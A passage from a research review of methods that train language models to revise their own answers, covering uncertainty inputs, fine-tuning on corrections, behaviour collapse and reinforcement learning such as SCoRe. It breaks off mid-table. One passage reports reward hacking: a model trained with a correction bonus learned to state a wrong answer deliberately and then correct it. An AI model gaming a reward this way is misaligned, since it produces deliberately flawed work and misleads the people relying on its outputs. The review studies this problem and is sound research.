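| Neither (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 68.0% | 68.1% |

For Llama-3-8B, confidence alone gave most of the gain. For Mistral-7B, it gave only 0.3 of the 2.7 points, and the rest appeared only when the input also included semantic entropy. For both models, semantic entropy alone gave worse results than no uncertainty score.

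The researchers also trained a separate model to judge whether a given answer was right, which is closer to what a reviser must do. On SciQ, including both numbers raised the accuracy of the Llama-3 version from 79.0% to 86.4%. However, unlike an ordinary uncertainty signal, the confidence was computed from the answer key. A value of 0 means that every sampled answer was wrong, and a value of 1 means that every one was right, so either value reveals whether any given sample is right. The result would apply to real use only if the model did equally well with predicted values.

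### Words in place of numbers

Dong, Wu and colleagues (*FAITH*, 2026) argue that a bare number means little to a language model, so they replace it with a description in words. They sample six answers per question. The model "has knowledge" if at least one answer is right, and it is "honest" if all six have the same meaning. Combining the two labels gives four possible states, and a separate model learns to predict the state from the question.

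After supervised fine-tuning only, Llama3-8B reached an average precision of 72.3% with the verbal states and 70.2% with the numbers from UAlign. Mistral-7B reached 71.9% and 65.6%, respectively. The wording may not be the reason for the improvement, because replacing the numbers with verbal states also reduced two numerical scales to four categories. Testing four meaningless labels, such as A to D, would show whether the words themselves help.

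Dong and colleagues also trained a second model to revise the answers. It receives the question, the uncertainty state, one of the six sampled answers and three passages from Wikipedia, and is trained to produce the right answer. This is the closest later work to the SciQ experiment, but here the reviser has outside information from the passages. Adding the reviser raised Llama3-8B's precision from 83.0% to 84.2% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 80.3% to 80.6% on SciQ. With Mistral-7B, it lowered precision on SciQ from 83.7% to 81.4%. On TriviaQA, 87% of the reviser's changes were successful corrections. The main experiments don't compare revisers with and without the uncertainty state, so the passages could account for all of the benefit.

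There is very little direct evidence on training a language model to revise with an uncertainty score. It consists mainly of the SciQ experiment and SGIC. FAITH is similar but uses words instead of a numerical score, and it adds outside passages. None of the three reports a test with constant or shuffled scores. Only SGIC reports results without scores, and that comparison also changed the rule for selecting the final answer.

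### Confidence as a trigger or a training target

Most other recent work keeps the score out of the reviser's input. In Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, the model learns to state its confidence more accurately, and a low value then prompts a revision. The training loss averages a squared error over the confidence levels the model might state:

loss = q0 × (y − 0)² + q1 × (y − 0.01)² + … + q100 × (y − 1)²

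Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q0 to q100 are the model's probabilities of stating confidences from 0% to 100%. If the answer is wrong and the model has a 70% chance of stating 90% confidence and a 30% chance of stating 50%, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.642. Always stating 10% would reduce the loss to 0.01. For Llama-3.1-8B, this training lowered the average gap between confidence and accuracy over five datasets from 0.277 to 0.108. Li and colleagues report that better calibration also improved self-correction, but they did not train the revision step.

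*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained revision in a model that judges which of two responses is better. The model gives a quick verdict, then writes a reflection unless one verdict is at least 148 times as probable as the other. This ratio is not part of the model's input. Average accuracy over three benchmarks was 76.8% without reflection, 81.1% with reflection on uncertain cases and 82.9% with reflection on every case. Reflecting only on uncertain cases therefore saved computation but missed some useful revisions. Training also made the model less confident in its quick verdicts, so a threshold chosen before training would trigger more reflections afterwards. The cut-offs that define an uncertainty score could become outdated in the same way.

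The meaning of a score can also differ between models. *CoRefine* (2026) uses a separate controller to track confidence through the whole reasoning text and decide whether to refine the answer, without training a reviser. A DeepSeek model's confidence rose during correct solutions and then jumped near the end, while a Qwen3 model's confidence fell in both correct and incorrect solutions, but more steeply in incorrect ones. A reviser trained on one model's scores might therefore misinterpret another's.

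Some models learn to estimate how reliable their output is as part of revising it. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that fills in hidden tokens in any order and can hide a token again if it seems wrong. The model trains on errors from its own predictions, because training on random errors would waste effort on mistakes it would not make. This supports training on a model's own errors, but the model estimates its own confidence instead of receiving a score from outside.

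The control with shuffled scores does exist in a study where confidence is a training target. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, paused reasoning models at intermediate points, made them give a trial answer and computed its confidence from the token probabilities. They then fine-tuned each model to predict this confidence as a percentage. The loss covered only the percentage, yet the models went on to write shorter reasoning with little change in accuracy. In the control, the researchers shuffled the percentages among the training examples:

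| Training target | Gemma-4-E2B, tokens | Accuracy | Nemotron-Nano-8B, tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7,065 | 48.7% | 9,996 | 60.0% |
| Real confidence | 6,242 | 48.3% | 9,025 | 58.3% |
| Shuffled confidence | 7,057 | 48.7% | 10,392 | 57.1% |

Shuffling the percentages stopped Gemma's reasoning from getting shorter and made Nemotron's slightly longer, so the effect depended on matching each percentage to the right point in the reasoning. To run the same test on a reviser, one would only need to randomly reassign the scores in its training and test inputs.

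## What supervised training on errors changes and where it fails

Only a few experiments have used uncertainty scores, and researchers have more often studied training on corrections without them. Models fine-tuned this way tend to change fewer right answers to wrong ones, but they correct few additional wrong answers, and their first answers often improve more than their revisions.

### Fewer broken answers, few extra repairs

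Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the two sets of corrections described earlier, its successful revisions and the assembled pairs, with and without keep pairs. They tested each model on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. These were the results in percent, with the published outcomes converted to fix and break rates:

| Training data | First answer right | Revised answer right | Fix rate | Break rate |
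|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| Successful revisions | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| Successful revisions and keep pairs | 53.6 | 54.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Assembled pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| Assembled pairs and keep pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

Revision lowered the original model's score by 11.2 points. The prompt probably caused much of this drop, because it included the sentence "There might be an error in the solution above". With the prompts from Self-Refine, the score fell by only 1.0 point.

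Training on assembled pairs turned the loss of 11.2 points into a gain of 1.8, an improvement of 13.0 points. Of these, 12.2 came from breaking fewer right answers and only 0.8 from fixing more wrong ones. The final gain could be due to chance. The trained model fixed 27 answers and broke 18, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time if fixes and breaks were equally likely.

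Training on successful revisions alone slightly raised the break rate. Both training sets contained only changes from wrong to right, so the share of keep pairs cannot explain why the two models behaved so differently. The difference may arise because the assembled targets are ordinary solutions, so a model that imitates them may learn to solve the problem again, whereas the successful revisions were responses to a prompt that hinted at an error.

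When Kumar and colleagues asked for ten successive attempts, the model trained on assembled pairs did not improve after the second.

### Behaviour collapse

Keep pairs made the model less likely to break right answers, but also less likely to fix wrong ones. Adding them to the successful revisions cut the break rate from 35.4% to 4.1% and more than halved the fix rate. With keep pairs added to the assembled pairs, revision did not change the verdict on any of the 500 problems. This outcome, in which a model trained to revise leaves its first answer almost unchanged, is called behaviour collapse.

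The collapsed model was the only one that never corrected itself, but it still had the highest final accuracy in the table because its first answers were better than those of most of the other models. A researcher who compared only final accuracies would therefore choose it over models that did correct themselves.

To see how much the models rewrote, Kumar and colleagues measured the edit distance between the first answer and the revision, which is the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other. They divided it by the combined length of the two answers. Changing "The answer is 24" to "The answer is 8" takes two character changes, and the answers have 31 characters in total, so the ratio is 2/31, or about 0.06. An exact copy has a ratio of zero.

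The original model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution. The fine-tuned models made much smaller edits, and often made none. The model trained on assembled pairs edited somewhat more, but its edits on new problems differed from those on the training problems, which suggests that it had not learned a general way to revise.

Changing one number can fix a solution or ruin it, so a low ratio does not show that a revision is harmless or useless. Exact copies are clearer evidence of collapse, because a model that copies a wrong answer has not corrected it.

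The researchers used greedy decoding, which may have made the collapse look more complete than it was. If a trained model had a 60% chance of repeating its answer and a 40% chance of starting a different one, it would change two answers in five with sampling but none with greedy decoding. A test at a higher temperature could show whether some ability to revise remained.

### Distribution shift

Fine-tuning can change which mistakes a model makes, so a fixed training set may become outdated. To test whether this distribution shift matters, Kumar and colleagues gave the model, throughout training, both fixed first answers from the original model and first answers it wrote itself.

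As training went on, the model learned to correct more errors in a fixed set of answers from an earlier version of itself, on both training problems and new ones. But its correction rate on its current answers fell substantially.

Better first answers could also lower the correction rate by leaving only the harder problems to correct. This is unlikely to explain much of the difference in the main experiment, where training on assembled pairs barely changed first-answer accuracy on the test problems.

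A second experiment tested Gemini 1.0 Pro on short programming tasks. After fine-tuning on assembled pairs, the model could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%. But when it revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, whereas before fine-tuning, revision had raised accuracy from 53.7% to 56.7%.

Besides using programs the model had not written, the repair test included only faulty ones, so the model had no correct answers to break, and its tasks came from a different collection. But the model's fix rate on its own errors also fell, from about 17% to 10%, so breaking correct programs was not the only problem. The test on the model's own programs has only 164 tasks, so the 1.8-point loss amounts to three programs.

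Developers can reduce distribution shift by training on on-policy data, which the current model produces. Kumar and colleagues conclude that this can solve distribution shift but not behaviour collapse, because a model can also learn to copy its newest answers. They then used reinforcement learning to address both problems.

### Errors and retractions in pretraining

Another approach is to include mistakes and corrections in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Ye and colleagues compared this with adding the same material later. They found that inserting errors followed by retractions could raise the accuracy of small models on computer-generated problems.

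The problems involved chains of quantities, with simple arithmetic. In nearly all the mistakes, the model tried to compute a quantity before it had the values needed. For example, it might start computing the total number of backpacks in a school before working out how many each room held. The inserted errors imitated this by naming a quantity that the model could not yet compute.

Ye and colleagues first examined models trained only on error-free solutions. A very small amount of extra training produced a detector that could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. That figure covers every quantity in the problem, but when a model had just made its first mistake, the detector recognised it only about 60% of the time.

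Ye and colleagues then used the detector during generation. Whenever it flagged an error, the software deleted the latest sentence and sampled a new one, up to ten times per solution. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. On problems that needed 23, this method raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector would have added about 7 points, according to their slides. Pretraining on errors and retractions raised accuracy to about 95%.

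Even with perfect error detection, sampling again left about 15% of the problems unsolved. Ye and colleagues suggest that after a mistake the network must reorganise its internal computation to find a different step, which random sampling rarely makes it do.

Next, they took the models pretrained on error-free text and fine-tuned them on the solutions with retractions. Most of these runs used LoRA, with different numbers of added parameters. The accuracies below are averages over all the test sets, with a 20% chance of an inserted error before each step:

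| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error-free pretraining only | 91.8% |
| Then the smallest LoRA, errors included in the loss | 85.2% |
| Then the smallest LoRA, errors excluded from the loss | 90.5% |
| Then the best LoRA setting | 92.9% |
| Then fine-tuning of all parameters | 96.9% |
| Pretraining on errors and retractions | 96.2% |

The smallest LoRA runs made the models worse, especially when the loss included the errors. Larger runs improved the models by about one point at most. Ye and colleagues conclude from this that detection is easy to add but correction is not, and that developers should include corrections in pretraining.

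Fine-tuning all the parameters worked as well as pretraining on the corrections, so the model could still learn to repair errors at a later stage. But this fine-tuning took as much text as the original pretraining, and it did no better than using corrections throughout a training run of the same total length. The results therefore support the narrower conclusion that a small update is not enough to teach repair to a model that has never seen a correction. Commercial models have probably seen some corrections in ordinary text, which may be why Tsui could make Llama-3.1-8B correct more inserted errors by fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples.

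It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from correction. Models pretrained with a 20% chance of error retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average. Each retraction in the training text shows which step would be wrong at that point, so the models may have learned to avoid such steps in the first place.

Errors did not have to be realistic to help in this setting. Ye and colleagues made artificial ones by taking a quantity from later in the same solution, inserting its name too early and then retracting it. A program can do this without analyzing the problem. Training on these errors raised accuracy on the 23-operation problems from 78% to 91%. However, when the chance of such an insertion was 50%, average accuracy over all the tests fell to 74.6%, far below that of error-free pretraining. Some of the retracted steps were valid, so training on too many retractions may teach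 a model to reject good steps.

Training on artificial errors worked much less well in the Sudoku and multiplication experiments, where models failed to recognise most of their natural mistakes. In the problems Ye and colleagues used, one kind of mistake accounts for almost every failure, so natural mistakes are far easier to imitate there. Their result may not hold for tasks where models fail in many ways.

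### A reviser that knows the verdict

*Self-Distillation Zero* reports larger gains from fine-tuning on a model's own revisions. The researchers sampled one answer to each of 10,000 questions, and about half were right. They then had the model write three revisions of every answer and kept about 6,000 examples in which the revision was right. They did this separately for mathematics and programming.

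An answer key determined which phrase followed the model's first answer. The phrase was "Let me rephrase the above solution." after a right answer and "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over." after a wrong one. This phrase was an oracle label, so the model did not have to work out whether its first answer was wrong. The label gave no information about where the mistake was.

Training combined two losses. The first was computed only on the revision, with the question, first answer and phrase as input. The second was computed on the whole text, with only the question as input, so the model also learned to write the first answer and the phrase. This encourages the model to judge its own answer and start over within a single response.

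Average accuracy over eight mathematics and programming benchmarks rose from 49.8% to 57.6% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and from 41.1% to 50.3% for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. These gains of 7.8 and 9.2 points are for single responses, without a second request or an oracle label at test time, so they do not measure how well the models revise a finished answer.

More than half of the improvement appeared without any revisions in the training data. Fine-tuning the same models on only their own right answers raised accuracy by 4.5 points for Qwen and 5.6 for Olmo. Training on revisions added another 3.3 and 3.6 points. It also made the responses much longer. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen's average response grew from 3,708 to 8,458 tokens, so some of the extra accuracy may have come from more computation.

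A second phase of training shortened the responses again. The model wrote one answer to each new question. A frozen copy of the model from the first phase then received that answer and the verdict on it, and computed probabilities for every token. Training moved the model's own probabilities, computed without the verdict, towards the copy's. This is called on-policy self-distillation, because the model learns from a better-informed copy of itself on answers it has just written.

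To measure revision directly, the researchers had Qwen answer AIME questions, supplied the correct phrase and asked for a revision. They also trained versions with each loss alone:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Single responses, eight benchmarks | First answer, AIME | Revised with verdict, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 59.6% | 60.7% |
| Revision loss only | 52.2% | 62.1% | 66.7% |
| Whole-text loss only | 56.4% | 65.4% | 67.9% |
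| Both losses | 57.6% | 66.7% | 71.7% |
| Both losses, then self-distillation | 60.3% | 68.3% | 73.6% |

The two losses improved largely different skills. Training with the whole-text loss alone improved single responses by 6.6 points, compared with 7.8 points with both losses. Training with the revision loss alone improved single responses by only 2.4 points, but it raised the gain from revision from 1.1 to 4.6 points, close to the 5.0 points with both losses.

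After self-distillation, Qwen's first answers averaged 3,518 tokens, fewer than before any training, and phrases such as "let me start over" became less common, yet accuracy rose. Much of the final model's improvement therefore seems to come from avoiding errors rather than correcting them in its response.

The gain from revision should be compared with the gain from a fresh attempt. After the first phase, a single AIME answer from Qwen was right 66.7% of the time, but at least one of eight answers was right for 86.7% of the problems. A fresh attempt at each problem it got wrong would therefore succeed some of the time, without using the first answer. Since the phrase also told the model to start over, the 5.0-point gain does not show that it learned from its mistake. The thousand reported AIME questions must include many repeats of the same 30 problems.

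In ordinary use, an uncertainty signal would have to replace the verdict. Suppose it flags 60% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, as in the earlier example with an AUROC of about 0.71. The 5.0-point gain implies that the model with both losses repaired about 15% of its errors, if rephrasing broke no right answers. Revising only the flagged errors would then add 3.0 points, but breaking 15% of the flagged right answers would cancel that gain. *Self-Distillation Zero* does not report how often the model breaks right answers when told they are wrong. The rate could be high, because in training the phrase "this response is not correct" followed only wrong answers.

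Using the answer key to select revisions was also important. In a separate experiment on an arithmetic puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B solved 41.0% of problems before training, 52.9% after training on unfiltered revisions and 63.0% after training only on revisions that reached the right answer.

### Corrections that a model can predict but does not make

In the usual form of self-distillation, a better-informed copy of the model sees a worked solution. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (late 2026) tested whether seeing the solution helps that copy correct errors and whether the model in training learns to do the same.

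The worked solution helped the copy recover. The copy continued solutions by three Qwen3 models that had been cut off just after a mistake. It recovered in 48.5–66.0% of cases without the worked solution, depending on the model's size, and in 74.5–88.5% with it.

But when the researchers asked the copy whether partial solutions were correct so far, it flagged only 13.0–25.5% of those that contained an error, even with the worked solution available. Unreadable replies counted as failures, which lowered the figures somewhat. The copy could apparently reach the right answer by following the worked solution without recognising what had gone wrong. Ye and colleagues found much stronger detection, but they trained a detector for one simple type of error, while this test used a prompt and covered varied mathematics.

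The researchers then trained directly on corrections. For each wrong solution in a set, GPT-5.6-Sol marked an error and wrote an instruction for repairing it. The better-informed copy used this instruction and the worked solution to continue from the error. The researchers kept continuations that reached the right answer and made sense without the hidden material, then chose the shortest for each question.

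This left 125 questions for the 4-billion-parameter model and 102 for the 8-billion-parameter one. They held out 25 and 20 of these for testing and trained on the other 100 and 82. The loss covered the correction but not the error before it. In the table, a lower loss per token means that the model predicts the held-out corrections better. The other rows show the percentage of right answers, averaged over three training runs:

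| Measure | 4B, before | 4B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token on held-out corrections | 0.414 | 0.361 | 0.418 | 0.385 |
| Continuing from an error | 91.5 | 87.7 | 86.3 | 86.9 |
| Starting from the question | 88.0 | 87.2 | 87.5 | 90.6 |
| Five sets of competition problems | 60.4 | 53.2 | 62.5 | 60.1 |

Both models became better at predicting corrections, but neither clearly became better at recovering from errors. The model is given the start of each correction when the loss is computed, but to recover without help it has to start the correction itself. So a model can learn how a correction usually continues without learning when to start one.

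However, the test of recovery is weak. It has only 25 questions, so the smaller model's loss of 3.8 percentage points amounts to about one question. The models also recovered from 86–92% of the errors before training, which left little room for improvement. The researchers call the experiment a small pilot.

The losses on competition problems are better established, and experiments point to a cause. In one experiment, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on its own correct answers to the same questions for the same number of updates. Its average fell by 0.7 points instead of 7.2, so repeated training on a few questions was not enough to cause the larger loss.

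A stricter comparison used 76 errors that the original model could correct without seeing the worked solution. One version of the model trained on these unaided corrections, and another trained on corrections of the same errors written with the solution, matched for length. The version trained on unaided corrections scored 59.5% on the competition problems, and the other scored 53.2%. Since the errors were the same, something in the assisted corrections lowered the score. They may skip reasoning that a model needs when it has no solution to follow.

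### What could explain the different results

The apparent conflict arises partly because the two results measure different things. *Self-Distillation Zero* reports gains of 7.8 and 9.2 points in single responses, while the pilot's main result concerns recovery from an error already in the text. A model can improve its single responses by making fewer mistakes, even if its ability to recover from them stays the same.

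A second difference is that the reviser in *Self-Distillation Zero* was always told whether its answer was wrong. This cannot be the only difference, because in one test of the pilot, the models received an explicit repair instruction along with the error, and training on corrections still did not help. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 91.2%.

The source of the corrections may matter more. In *Self-Distillation Zero*, the model wrote each revision knowing only whether its answer was correct, so it could produce every target with little help. The pilot's corrections came from a copy of the model that had seen a worked solution, and the comparison with unaided recoveries suggests that this harmed the model. The pilot also had at most 100 training questions, compared with about 6,000 revisions in *Self-Distillation Zero*, and none of the pilot's examples kept or rephrased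 a correct answer.

The models also started from different points. *Self-Distillation Zero* used models that normally give fairly short answers and had much to gain from learning to start over. The pilot used Qwen3 with its long reasoning mode on, in which a model may already check and restart its work. *Self-Distillation Zero* also reports that training Qwen3-4B in this mode with an existing form of self-distillation, based on worked solutions, lowered accuracy on three competition sets by 8.3–10.8 points. With the mode off during training, two of the three scores stayed about the same and the other fell by 3.1 points.

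An experiment could separate these explanations by training one model on two sets of corrections for the same errors, one written with only the verdict and the other with a worked solution. Each set would need enough questions, including some that the model first answered correctly. The experiment could then measure the fix and break rates when the model revises with the true verdict, with no verdict and with a false one. If the model did well only with the true verdict, it would have learned to act on a reliable report of an error but would still need another source for that report.

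## Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts

Kumar and colleagues' method, Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning (SCoRe), trains the model to correct answers it has just written, which avoids distribution shift. Training has two stages to prevent behaviour collapse.

### Why rewarding only the revised answer leads to collapse

The obvious approach is to have the model answer a question and revise its answer, then reward it with 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When Kumar and colleagues tried this on MATH, both the first and revised answers became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow. The model soon stopped changing most of its answers.

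A model earns this reward of 1 whether it corrects a wrong first answer or repeats a right one, so the reward does not favour learning to correct. The same parameters produce the first answer and the revision, so practice on revisions improves first answers too. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) reports this effect in a model that writes code to reproduce charts and receives feedback between attempts. Its first attempts improved even though training treated them as fixed context.

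Collapse also tends to sustain itself, because a model that rarely changes its answers produces few successful corrections to reward. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) added "Wait" to the responses of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model for images and text. Only 0.3% of its answers went from wrong to right, and 0.2% went from right to wrong.

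### The two stages of SCoRe

Let y1 be the first answer and y2 the revised one, and let r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stage one trains the model to maximise the average of:

r(y2) − β2 × KL1

KL1 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's first answers have moved from those of the original model:

KL1 = average of log(probability of y1 now / probability of y1 in the original model)

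Suppose the original model gives each of two answers half the time. If training changes the shares to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero if the shares stay the same. Kumar and colleagues set β2 to 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for programming. This penalty keeps the first answers close to the original model's, so the model can increase its reward mainly by revising better.

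Stage two starts from the resulting model and trains both answers. It maximises the average of:

r(y1) + r(y2) + α × [r(y2) − r(y1)] − β1 × (KL1 + KL2)

KL2 is the same divergence for revisions, and β1 is only 0.01, so first answers can now improve. The term with α is a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one and a penalty for the reverse. With α = 10, the value used in the experiments, the four outcomes earn these rewards before the KL penalty:

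| First answer | Revised answer | Reward for first answer | Bonus | Reward for revision, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | +10 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total reward of 11, while two right answers earn 2. If the first answer received credit for the total, the model could earn more by answering wrong and then correcting itself. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by crediting each answer only with its own reward, so a right first answer always earns more than a wrong one.

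They also tried counting 80% of the revision's reward towards the first answer, with α = 1, and the model again stopped correcting itself. This is probably because the first answer then earns 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 if it is right and stays right, but only 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 if it is wrong and the model corrects it.

The reward for a revision can also be written as 11 × r(y2) − 10 × r(y1). Since r(y1) is already fixed when the revision begins, subtracting 10 × r(y1) changes the reward of every possible revision by the same amount. On average, the bonus should therefore have much the same effect as multiplying r(y2) by eleven.

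Ding and colleagues trained a model to write an answer, a marker and a correction in a single response. The whole response earned one reward, which was 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.75 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −0.25 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. After about 200 training steps, the model began to reason correctly, state a wrong answer anyway and then correct it. When the reward was 1 or 0 for the final answer alone, its accuracy stayed almost the same before and after the correction.

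Their solution resembles stage one of SCoRe. At first, they updated the model only on the correction and used a KL penalty to limit changes to the first answer. Later, they also trained on the first answer, but only when the correction had not changed the verdict. To get more examples of successful correction, they took eight responses, paired every first answer with every correction, and selected 16 of the 64 pairs, balancing good and bad outcomes.

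The trained model averaged 71.7% over seven benchmarks, compared with 70.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning with 16 fresh responses per question. Its average fell to 67.4% without the recombined pairs and to 68.6% with random pairs, so how the pairs were chosen mattered.

### Results on mathematics and programming

Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH and tested it on 500 other problems from the same collection. They trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and tested it on HumanEval. These were the results in percent, with the published outcomes converted to fix and break rates:

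| Test and model | First answer right | Revised answer right | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |
| HumanEval, original | 53.7 | 56.7 | 17.1 | 9.1 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 32.1 | 5.8 |

After training, revision raised accuracy by 4.4 points on MATH and 12.2 points on HumanEval. On MATH, the model corrected 29 wrong answers and made 7 correct answers wrong. If the two kinds of change were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests.

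In one problem, the model had to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. It first calculated 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. In its revision, it replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, and got 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

Revision accounts for only part of the improvement on MATH. The paper reports that revised accuracy rose 23.0 points, from 41.4% to 64.4%, but asking the original model to revise its answers had lowered its accuracy by 11.2 points. Measured from the original model's first answers, the rise is 11.8 points, of which 7.4 came from better first answers and 4.4 from revision. On HumanEval, first answers became slightly worse, so the whole rise of 10.9 points came from revision.

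Training requires an answer key or program tests to compute the rewards, but the request to revise doesn't indicate whether the model's answer is right, and the model gets no uncertainty score.

To see which parts of the method mattered, Kumar and colleagues changed one at a time on MATH:

| Training | First answer right | Revised answer right | Gain from revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
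| First answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No stage one | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No bonus in stage two | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on successful revisions in stage two | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on first answers reached 61.8% accuracy without revision. The full method's final accuracy was 2.6 points higher, but it required two answers per question. Removing either stage one or the bonus roughly halved the gain from revision. These variants solved only 9 to 15 fewer problems than the full method, so the exact contribution of each part is uncertain.

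Revision also made majority voting more accurate. Voting over 32 independent answers per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting over 16 independent answers and one revision of each raised it by 10.5 points. This comparison matches the number of answers but not the number of tokens. Gu and colleagues found no such advantage when they voted over revised answers from reasoning models without this training.

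The method trained the model on only one round of revision. When Kumar and colleagues asked for up to ten attempts, accuracy rose slightly after the second and then levelled off.

### Training verification with revision

SCoRe rewards a correct revision without asking the model to say whether its first answer was wrong. *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes that judgment a separate step. The model writes a solution and then a verification that ends in a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". It keeps writing and checking new solutions until the verdict is "correct".

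Training started with supervised fine-tuning on 3,100 to 4,600 examples, depending on the model. The wrong solutions in these examples came from the model's own samples, and examples for harder problems included more of them. The loss covered the verifications and the final correct solution but not the wrong ones.

Ma and colleagues then compared two kinds of reward. The outcome reward is +1 for the whole text if the last solution is right and −1 otherwise. The process reward scores every solution and every verdict separately. Suppose the model writes a wrong solution, correctly rejects it, writes a right solution and accepts it. The outcome reward is +1, and the process rewards are −1, +1, +1 and +1. These were the accuracies on the same 500 MATH problems, in percent:

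| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | With process rewards | With outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.0 | 49.6 | 53.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 51.2 | 61.2 | 65.4 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 81.6 | 83.4 | 84.4 |

The rise from 51.0% to 81.6% is weak evidence of self-correction, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had no instruction tuning and the developer's instruction-tuned version scores 83.2%. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same number of long solutions from another reasoning model raised its score to 80.2%. Reinforcement learning then added 1.8 or 2.8 points to the fine-tuned model, depending on the reward. Both rewards raised its fix rate and lowered its break rate, which is better evidence that it learned to correct itself.

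Ma and colleagues also compared two ways of checking an answer. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved the problem again, it recognised 91.2% of right first answers and 56.7% of wrong ones. When it examined the answer without re-solving the problem, it recognised 82.8% of right answers and 68.0% of wrong ones. The researchers chose the second method because its verdicts were more balanced, although it rejected about twice as many right answers.

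*ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reduced the verdict to a single token, which the model produces after an answer to either end the response or start a revision. The probability of the end token serves as a confidence score, so this training creates an uncertainty signal.

They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected texts instead of rewards for new attempts:

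loss = −log σ(β × [log(preferred now / preferred before) − log(rejected now / rejected before)])

"Now" is a text's probability in the trained model, "before" is its probability in the original model, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training first taught the model to prefer the end marker after right answers and the revision marker after wrong ones. Training then added the reference solution after the revision marker.

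A Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached 28.1% accuracy on GSM8K when trained in this order, compared with 22.6% when it learned both skills at once and 26.2% when it was fine-tuned on its own correct answers and the reference solutions. The AUROC of its verdicts was 0.76 when trained in this order and 0.71 with combined training.

Lee and colleagues also report that revising worked better than discarding the answer and trying again. But the revision used greedy decoding, while the new attempt was sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and this difference alone could explain the result. Using the confidence scores as weights in a vote over eight answers raised accuracy only from 33.2% to 33.9%.

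### Preferences between individual steps

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*, from August 2026, applies preference training to single steps. The model first learns to prefer a right next step to a wrong one. It then sees a solution that contains a wrong step and learns to prefer a correction over the next step of the faulty reasoning. The correction is a phrase that flags the error, followed by the right step. In a second version, GPT-4o adds an explanation of what went wrong.

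The researchers trained seven models and averaged each model's accuracy over four sets of mathematics and science problems. Compared with training models only to prefer right steps over wrong ones, adding corrections raised these averages by 0.1 to 2.3 points, with a mean gain of about 1 point. With explanations, the mean gain was about 1.3 points. On MATH, Qwen2-7B-Instruct improved from 55.7% to 57.1% with preference training alone, 58.6% with corrections and 59.1% with explanations.

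Gains were generally smaller for newer models, which may already correct themselves more often. The paper describes the method as reinforcement learning, but all seven models trained on wrong steps from the same fixed collection rather than on new attempts, so most of the errors were not their own. Distribution shift may therefore have limited the gains.

### When the model lacks the ability to build on

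Reinforcement learning can reward a successful correction only if the model sometimes produces one. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined this in Korean, where models reason less well than in English. Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 67.8% of a set of wrong student solutions in English but only 34.7% in Korean.

They first applied reinforcement learning directly, with a reward of +2 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and up to one point for the format. In another version, they first fine-tuned 100 neurons that were important for processing Korean. The training texts contained corrected solutions that moved from English to a mixture of the two languages and then to Korean. To test the models, they collected 100 wrong answers per model from each of two problem sets. The table shows the percentage that each model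 corrected:

| Model and problems in Korean | Reinforcement learning alone | After tuning the neurons |
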